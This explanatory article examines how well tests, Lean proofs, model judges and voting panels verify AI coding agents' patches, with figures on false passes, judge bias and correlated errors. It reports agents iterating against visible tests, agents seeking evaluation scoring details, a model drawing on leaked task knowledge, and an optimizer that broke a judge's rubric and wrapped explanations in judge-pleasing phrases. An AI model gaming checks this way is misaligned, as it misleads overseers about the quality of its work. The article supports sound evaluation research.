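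Overly strict tests make a failure less informative. With the good suite, a failure lowered the user's estimate that the patch was correct from 70% to below 5%. If the suite also rejected a third of correct patches, a failure would still leave a 44% chance that the patch was correct, so the user should read the failing test before discarding the patch.

Fixing one kind of error can introduce the other. The *SWE-ABS* researchers had to revise or remove some of their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests depended on peculiarities of the developers' fix. Wu and colleagues describe an older filter that rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones, but it also rejected 16 of 194 patches that human developers had written.

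### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so a valid proof can still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose the user wants a proof that the patched program never shows a negative balance on an invoice. Someone writes a Lean statement that defines the balance as the total minus the payments and declares both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so $2 - 3 = 0$. The balance in the theorem cannot be negative, whatever the customer pays, so the kernel will accept a very short proof. The program itself uses integers and can still show a balance of −1.

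Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five collections of Lean problems and their later versions for such errors. The collections held about 10,000 problems, including duplicates. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. One problem assumed that no number smaller than $N$ was a period of a certain sequence, although zero always counts as a period. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the "theorem" had an easy proof with no mathematical content.

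Some of these errors make a benchmark harder by making problems unprovable. The researchers picked 20 problems that were unprovable as written, and two AI provers solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) identifies 16 unprovable problems in one popular collection, with causes as small as a missing bracket.

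Other errors make a problem easier than its author intended. The AI system Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal statement was weaker than Erdős had meant. Nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026), an evaluation posted on GitHub, reports that Aristotle produced verified proofs for 97.6% of 823 problems from a classic analysis text, but that only 67.3% of the formal statements matched the original problems. So at most 69% of the verified proofs proved the right theorem.

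Careful human review also misses errors. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing Lean statements for the main results of 50 papers from this leading journal. They reviewed each statement in depth, then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50, which the team corrected before release. In seven other papers, the published theorem itself was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one.

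Formal statements about software have the same problem. When Ma and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write formal specifications for the SWE-bench tasks, only 56% passed an audit by a panel of AI models. Most of the failed specifications covered only some of the functions that the fix had to change, so a program could satisfy them and still contain the bug. Having the agent write its own specification did not help it solve more tasks, but giving it a correct one raised its success rate from 85% to about 95%.

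The checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in Lean, since fixed, that let a bogus proof of the theorem pass as checked.

### Graders that ignore the reference answer

A correct key helps only if the grader applies it. When an agent answers in sentences, a program may not be able to match its answer to the reference answer, so developers often give a judge the question and both answers and ask whether the two answers agree.

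*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow the reference answer when it contradicts what they learned in training. The researchers took questions from four datasets and paired each reference answer with a wrong replacement. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the replacement might be a plausible alternative, such as Jens Lehmann, or a random person from elsewhere in the dataset. They also wrote one response that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Each of 13 judges then graded both responses against both references. A judge that follows the reference should approve the Lehmann response when the reference is Lehmann and reject it when the reference is Buffon.

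The table shows the accuracy of five of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the researchers used random replacements.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that marked every response incorrect would score 50%. GPT-4o did no better, and Llama did worse. Plausible replacements caused smaller losses. GPT-5 lost less than three points on every dataset, so the problem may be minor in the strongest current models.

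The judges could do the task. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched the answer a judge would have given on its own. Losses were larger for famous names and for facts that never change, where a model's training presumably left the strongest associations. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2.

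The replaced references were false, which could excuse the judges, but a judge with outdated knowledge would treat a correct reference the same way. If a company changed its billing rules last month, a judge that learned the old rules may reject a patch that follows the new ones, even when given the new rules. The user then gets another model's opinion but thinks the patch was checked against an answer key.

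Ordinary programs can misapply a key too. Wu and colleagues describe an audit of SWE-bench in which researchers fixed the program that reads the test logs but didn't change the tests. The fix changed the recorded results for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified. In an older experiment on repairing the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter helped run the tests used to evaluate it.

### Optimizing against a fixed test

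A false-pass rate of 2% applies to a single wrong patch that the agent wrote without reference to the tests. It no longer applies if the agent can run the tests and keep trying until something passes. Suppose the bug is beyond the agent's ability, so that every patch it writes is wrong, and each one independently has a 2% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of $n$ patches passes is

$$1 - 0.98^n.$$

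If each wrong patch has a 2% chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 51% after 35 independent attempts and 87% after 100. For a user who sees only the patch that the agent finally submits, the false-pass rate has in effect risen from 2% to 87% after 100 attempts, though the tests are unchanged.

Real agents also read error messages and revise their patches, which can both improve the patches and help incorrect ones pass. Wu and colleagues tested agents on 449 tasks, showing them one set of tests and holding back another. Initially, 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its patches against the visible tests, 64 of 251 did. For GPT-4o, the number rose from 58 of 176 to 71 of 198. Revision increased the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 22 for each model, but the number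 that passed both sets rose by only eight for Claude and nine for GPT-4o.

The same thing can happen during training. SWE-bench tasks come from public code, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the developers' fix or details of the task description for some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows it had learned the parameter from a later release of the software.

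In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation looked for information about how they were scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to understand the scoring rather than to steal the answers.

The user can keep some tests informative by hiding them from the agent until it has submitted its final patch. The agent must not see their results either, because even a pass or fail gives it something to optimize against.

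### Whether ground truth is only opinion

Some outputs, such as long-range forecasts, have no answer key when the user needs one. Even once the outcome is known, that one result is little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was accurate. A company that follows strategy advice never learns how the alternative would have turned out. In matters of taste, a survey can establish which of two logos people prefer, but there may be no further fact about which is better.

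A sceptic could argue that every answer key is just a peer opinion written down earlier and given a more official name, because people wrote them all. Amazon's researchers come close to this view in *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article about DeepFact, and the DeepFact paper treats ground truth as a consensus that better evidence can revise. The view has plenty of support. A test suite records what some developer thought the program should do, and a Lean statement depends on someone's reading of a theorem. In a study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judgments per patch, and all five agreed on only 118 patches.

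The seven flawed theorems in Browning and colleagues' dataset are a good reason to doubt that truth in mathematics is settled opinion. The authors, the referees and the journal had accepted all seven. One theorem allowed a number $n$ to be zero, and it was false for $n = 0$ even before anyone noticed.

The DeepFact experiment also relied on answers that did not depend on consensus. The researchers had planted errors in hidden claims, so they knew those claims were wrong. Without those claims, they could have shown that the specialists' labels moved towards the fact-checker's, but not that the labels became more accurate.

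Most answer keys are less certain than a counterexample or a planted error, and they contain a good deal of opinion. But they have two protections against error. The author of a key fixed in advance has not seen the agent's output, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot sway them. And anyone who challenges the key has to give a reason that other people can check, and the correction applies to every output the key grades. Another model that reads the agent's output and approves it may still be right, but its verdict has neither protection.

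A key can lose this advantage if the systems it grades make most of the revisions. Huang and colleagues plan to let AI auditors make most future changes to their benchmark. They acknowledge that this could gradually fit it to those models' habits, so they plan to have experts re-examine it whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. Similarly, if the agent claims that a failing test is wrong, the user can ask someone who has not seen the patch to compare the test with the billing rules, and change the test only if that person finds a mistake.

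## Asking one other model

If no test covers the bug, the user can ask a second model to read the patch and decide whether it is correct. The measured true-pass and false-pass rates of such judges vary widely with the model and the task.

### How a judge is set up

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe the basic arrangement as a function with two inputs,

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C),$$

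where $x$ is the output under review, $C$ is whatever else the developer supplies, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. For a patch, $C$ might include the bug report, the surrounding code and a list of requirements. Apart from what it learned in training, the judge knows nothing beyond $x$ and $C$.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, built a judge like this at Google, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judge received a description of the bug, the patch, and a rubric that gave the cause of the bug and the requirements for a valid fix. It then wrote its reasoning, a label ("VALID" or "INVALID") and a short justification.

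The question can take other forms. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had judges choose the better of two answers, score a single answer, or grade an answer using a reference solution. A program then turns the verdicts into a score, such as the share of outputs the judge approved or the share of comparisons each system won.

Small details, such as the order of the answers, can change a model's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers and then swapped their order, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so 24% of the time. They therefore asked twice, once in each order, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

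The order in which the judge writes its reasons and its score also matters. A language model produces text from left to right, so reasons that come after the score cannot affect it. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, had a judge rate the code in 54 directories from 1 to 5. Putting the reasons first raised the share of ratings that exactly matched the reference ratings from 42.6% to 51.9%. Four earlier rounds of rewriting the grading instructions had not raised it.

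### Agreement with human preferences

The early case for using models as judges was that they predicted people's preferences well. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on chatbots' answers to 80 questions, and more votes from a public website where visitors compared two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4's choices matched the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

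This result does not show that a judge can tell whether an answer is true. In a comparison, the judge only picks the better of two answers, so if both are wrong, it can agree with every human voter and still choose a wrong answer. People may also prefer an answer for its tone or detail without checking it.

In the same paper, GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, it called an incorrect answer correct. It could solve at least one of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was grading misled it. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the failures to six, and showing it a reference solution reduced them to three.

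A judge can also rank systems well without rating individual answers well. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had business experts grade six models' answers to 413 executive tasks, then gave the same job to DeepSeek v4-Pro. The judge's rankings agreed with individual experts' rankings more closely than the experts' rankings agreed with each other's. But its ratings were too extreme. It gave the best model an average of 4.54 out of 5, while the experts gave it 4.14, and it gave the worst model 2.72, while the experts gave it 3.04. A company choosing between models may need only the ranking, but a user with one patch needs to know whether it is good enough.

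### How many errors judges catch

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, measured the two rates directly. The researchers gave 14 models 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students and asked for feedback that would help each student fix the program. All 14 models then judged the feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid, and these labels served as the answer key. Feedback was invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code the student had not written.

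Most of the judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid items. Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also approved the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. The choice of judge greatly affected the results. The experts judged 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

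Suppose the user's judge has a true-pass rate of 96% and a false-pass rate of 75%. With 70% of the agent's patches correct, the share it approves is

$$0.70 \times 0.96 + 0.30 \times 0.75 = 0.897.$$

Of 1,000 patches, the judge would approve 672 correct ones and 225 incorrect ones, so its approval raises the user's confidence only from 70% to about 75%. A rejection is more informative. The judge would reject only 103 patches, but 75 of them would be incorrect, so a rejection lowers the user's confidence to 27%.

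### Newer measurements

The 14 models in the Singapore study range from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025. Some newer tests have found the opposite problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

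*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found judges that were too strict. The five models it tested, including GPT-4o, often rejected correct code when asked whether programs met their specifications, and the problem became severe with more elaborate prompts. So the wording of the prompt can change a judge's error rates even when the model and the code stay the same.

Better models probably explain some of the difference between these results and the Singapore study, but the tasks differ too. A judge can compare code with a specification, but to judge feedback for a student, it has to work out what the student was trying to do. Newer judges can also be too lenient. *SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best small judges it tested were approvals of wrong answers.

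Shi and colleagues measured the case closest to the user's situation. Their judge reviewed 115 patches for 48 bugs, and every patch had already passed the test that reproduced its bug. Human raters using the same rubrics considered 44 of the patches valid and 71 invalid. The judge approved 41 of the valid patches and 22 of the 71 invalid ones, a false-pass rate of 31%. This is the kind of rate to use in the odds rule when a review follows a test, because it was measured only on patches that had passed one.

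Human raters had initially disagreed on 14 of the 22 patches that the judge wrongly approved. The rubrics also covered matters such as coding style, so some of the "invalid" patches may have fixed the bug. The judge's performance depended on these rubrics, which a model drafted and people then edited. With the unedited drafts, the judge approved only about two-thirds of the valid patches, partly because the drafts required details of the developers' own fix.

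The table applies these rates to a patch that starts with a 70% chance of being correct. The last row assumes that the strictest Verilog judge missed 3.5% of the buggy modules.

| Judge | True-pass rate | False-pass rate | After approval | After rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, Jain and colleagues | 96% | 75% | 75% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jain and colleagues | 84% | 47% | 81% | 41% |
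| Gemini 2.5 Pro with edited rubrics, Shi and colleagues | 93% | 31% | 88% | 19% |
| Strictest Verilog judge | 41% | 3.5% | 96% | 59% |

An approval from the strictest judge is far stronger evidence than one from the typical judge in the Singapore study, but a rejection from the strictest judge is very weak evidence. The user can't tell which row applies to a judge without knowing roughly how it behaves on similar work.

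### Self-preference

A model acting as a judge may favour its own output. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish whether models have this bias. The bias is hard to study because a strong model may prefer its own answers when they are in fact better.

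Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues. The study found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

If the reviewer and the coding agent use the same model, the reviewer may pass the agent's faulty patches more often than tests on other systems' work would suggest. Arnal and colleagues chose a judge that was not one of the six models they evaluated. The user can also choose a different model as the reviewer, although models from different companies can still make the same errors.

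### Work beyond the judge's ability

Checking a patch can be easier than writing one, but the judge model still has to understand what the patch does. A judge that cannot tell whether a patch handles two simultaneous payments correctly can still detect clear names, tidy structure and helpful comments. A wrong patch can have all of these, so a judge that relies on them will approve good and bad patches at similar rates.

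Wahi gives several examples from code reviews. One program repeatedly reserved memory and never released it, which would eventually crash it under heavy use. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5 and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. Another program contained passwords for live systems and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. Its review covered the relevant code but got the effect wrong, so an instruction to read more carefully would probably not have helped.

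Similar problems arise in specialist fields. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested GPT-4.1 and two other models on the qualifying exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. All three failed the written part, in which candidates draft a legal judgment. When other models marked these exam papers, their marks often differed from the official examiners'.

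A model that can do a task may still be poor at judging it, as GPT-4 was in maths. Jain and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at writing feedback but struggled to judge it. A model's score on a coding benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well it reviews code.

### What the judge can see

Some errors can't be detected from the output alone. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, one of which gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, but replied that the passages did not contain enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts, but found the error once the researchers showed it the passages.

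They measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each of three judges saw the claims with and without the document. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it leaves alone. Chance is 0.5. Without the document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

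With the document, the judge also wrongly flagged 15% of supported claims, down from 43%. Together, these figures imply that the judge's approval would raise a 70% prior to about 76% without the document and about 88% with it. For the invoice bug, the equivalent evidence would be the billing rules and the code that the patch affects, as well as the changed lines.

The judge does not need every available document. In another test, it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It found 98% as many errors as with the full text, with slightly more false alarms. But when the researchers gave it the source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

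A reference answer helps the judge only on some tasks. For questions with a single correct answer, it raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a reference summary to the original article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge flagged correct sentences that the reference omitted. Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect with patches, where their judge agreed with people less often when it had the developers' fix than when it had an edited rubric. Since most bugs have many correct fixes, the user should give the judge a list of requirements rather than one example solution.

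Following the comments of a badly informed judge can make good work worse. Kumar and colleagues had two small models answer prompts with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, and then revise their answers using a judge's comments. The initial answers met 84% of the requirements. After one round of comments from a judge that could see only the answers, the share fell to 70%, while simply telling the models to revise raised it to 87%. In another test, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, and its comments still lowered the share by eight points. Most of the paper's numerical predictions failed, so its measurements are more reliable than its theory of why judges behave this way.

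A judge can also gather evidence before deciding. In a survey of systems that run code, inspect files or look up documents, You and colleagues find that the improvement over ordinary judges is uneven. If a judge runs the patched program on an invoice dated the 31st and compares the result with the billing rules, it is using an answer key, so its verdict no longer depends only on its opinion of the code.

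### Optimizing against a judge

Anyone who knows what a judge tends to reward can write an output to sway it. An automatic process can also find what sways a judge, without anyone intending it. Wahi spent months running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The agents did work such as reviewing contracts for violations, and a judge checked whether their explanations matched those of human reviewers.

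In one case, new instructions required an agent to wrap every explanation in standard phrases full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding violations. A user who saw only the approvals would think the agent had improved greatly.

The process could also exploit the software around the judge. While trying to improve a judge of code quality, the optimizing model replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped producing ratings in the expected format, and the program recorded a 3 out of 5 whenever it could not read a rating. Because constant 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken version. A person noticed the mistake later.

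Wahi's own solution also includes a judge, which reviews proposed changes to the instructions. Over about 50 rounds, it approved six changes that made the agent's results worse, and one of them cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught these changes because it re-ran the evaluation after each one. Wahi concludes that a judge should only advise, and that its approval should never override a failed mechanical check.

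The study is a field report with limitations. All the models came from one family, most test sets had fewer than 20 cases, and each pass rate came from a single run. Human experts supplied only 15 of the reference ratings for the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated to match the experts' ratings supplied the rest. The results show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen elsewhere.

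Each time an agent retries a patch, a judge's approval becomes weaker evidence that the patch is correct. The same is true of a passing test, but the judge's approval weakens faster. A judge with a 31% false-pass rate and independent errors would approve at least one of five wrong patches about 84% of the time. The user should therefore keep the final review separate from any judge that the agent consulted while working.

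### The case for using a judge

A model judge costs very little. At the prices Kumar and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Flash can read 20,000 tokens and write a 1,000-token review for less than one cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 can do the same for about 13 cents. The experts in Arnal and colleagues' study needed about five hours to grade the six answers to each question, and more than 4,000 hours in total. A user can afford to have a model review every patch, even if people have time to read only a few.

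Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Before they had a shared rubric, Shi and colleagues' three raters often disagreed about whether a patch was valid. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For work with no answer key, such as an essay or a business plan, the realistic alternative to a model judge may be one hurried person or no review at all. Despite the failures he describes, Wahi considers model judges the only option for evaluating meaning at scale.

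Judges can be very accurate when the question is narrow. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones. It agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 reports, and both of its errors were real matches that it rejected. When the researchers checked every match it had accepted in the full evaluation, they found only one mistake.

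A judge can also save people time by filtering out bad work. At the rates Shi and colleagues measured, a judge reviewing 1,000 of the agent's patches would reject 207 of the 300 wrong ones, along with 48 correct ones. The user would then have 745 left to read, of which 93 would be wrong.

The judge's written reasons can be more useful than its verdict. If one of the reasons is that the patch will charge a customer twice when a payment arrives late, the user can write a test for that case and run it. If the test matches the billing rules and the patch fails it, the user has found a real error, no matter how unreliable the judge is in general.

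## Asking several models and counting votes

A user who doubts one reviewer can ask several. If at least two of three models from different companies approve the patch, a program can accept it. Developers often build panels like this to evaluate models, and the case for them goes back to an eighteenth-century theorem.

### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied groups that vote on a question with two possible answers. Suppose there are an odd number $n$ of voters, each is right with the same probability $p$, and they vote independently. The majority is then right with probability

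$$P_n = \sum_{i=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The Condorcet jury theorem states that if voters err independently and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with every pair of voters added and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of a panel of three is right 78.4% of the time, of a panel of nine 90.1%, and of a panel of 21 97.4%. The majority of a panel of nine is wrong only when at least five voters err on the same question, which is uncommon if they err for unrelated reasons.

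The theorem has two conditions, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors and systematic biases can erode or even reverse the advantage of voting. One condition is that each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time. For votes on patches, the condition has to hold separately for correct patches and incorrect ones. The typical judge in the Singapore study approved 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. A majority of nine such judges, voting independently, would approve nearly all the valid items and 95% of the invalid ones. Majority approval would then be weaker evidence than one judge's approval, although the judges are right most of the time overall. Requiring all nine to approve would work much better, passing 69% of valid items and 7.5% of invalid ones.

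The size of the majority matters too. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by $d$ votes is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^d}.$$

Once the votes are counted, the chance that the majority is right depends on its margin, not on the total number of voters. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. A 5–4 vote is only as reliable as one voter's opinion, because the other eight votes cancel out.

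The theorem's other condition is conditional independence. If all the voters make the same errors, the majority is right exactly as often as one voter. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.96 among Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek when they made calls on stocks. A majority of independent voters with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. The actual majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

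### How often models make the same mistake

The trading example is extreme, but shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. In its data from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

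Some of this agreement arises because wrong options aren't equally tempting, so even two people who had never met would pick the same wrong option more often than chance predicts. Errors in the answer keys could also contribute, since two models that gave the correct answer would both be marked wrong and counted as agreeing. But a tempting wrong option distorts a vote count just as much whatever makes it tempting.

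When two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers accounted for these shared features. This is a problem for panels, because a developer would naturally pick the most accurate models available. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

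Shared errors also distort the scores judges give. Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underestimated stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

To measure this kind of similarity, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

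$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected by chance. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Two independent models that are 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If they actually agreed 90% of the time, their similarity would be about 0.46.

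Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, when their measured accuracies were 41% and 51%. Self-preference is therefore only part of the problem, and a judge from another company may still favour the agent's patch if the two models are similar. The study also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

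More recent models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Jev, a system that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. Despite this difference in design, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer on the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, compared with the 50.3% expected if the verdicts were independent. On every rating task, the judges also agreed more with each other than with the human ratings. This may be partly because the human raters followed conventions missing from the instructions, so the judges could have been consistently stricter without misunderstanding the work.

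### Effective votes

A single number can summarize how much correlation costs a panel. Suppose $k$ judges are each right with probability $p$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of judges who are right:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

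For $n$ independent judges, the variance would be $p(1-p)/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main experiment, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the key. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided

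$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

effective votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The first five judges already supplied an average of 1.96.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli estimated how well independent judges would have done by simulating votes using each judge's measured error rates, separately for pairs on which people had disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. In the real data, all nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel did about as well as its best member, Qwen3-32B, which was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best judge clearly beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%.

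The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If judges this accurate had made their errors independently, they would almost never have all been wrong on the same pair.

Several remedies failed. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult pairs. In each of the three most similar pairs of judges, the two judges came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. Removing any one of six judges improved the panel's accuracy.

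Kohli's answer key can be disputed because it records the majority opinion about sentences that are often ambiguous. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most, and some of the judges' answers to those pairs are defensible. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because the same judges also made correlated errors on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed answers. Their error correlation there was 0.44, and their votes amounted to 1.99 effective votes. The panel scored 92.7%, below the best judge's 95.5%.

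Effective votes measure how much a panel's average varies, not how accurate the panel is. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations with an average error correlation of 0.36. They amounted to about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. A low number suggests that adding judges will help little, but it doesn't show that the panel is worse than its best member.

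The limit can also be expressed as an error rate. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each judge's verdict depends partly on a factor that all the judges share. If each judge is right with probability $p$, even an infinitely large majority then has an error rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

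where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judges' underlying scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between their errors, so it can't be compared directly with Kohli's figure. Among pairs of open models from different families, Li and Hai found an average of about 0.6. At that level, judges who are right 80% of the time could reduce their 20% error rate to about 14%, however many of them voted. Asking the same model several times was almost useless. The median correlation between its answers was 1.00.

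### Better ways to count

A better method might give less weight to judges that repeat each other. Kohli tried three methods. The first estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone and was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. The second weighted judges by their measured accuracy and reached 72.2%, even though it had access to some of the correct answers. The third used the correlations between judges, and its results were inconsistent. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on another dataset from 88.7% to 86.2%. Neither of the other two methods closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one.

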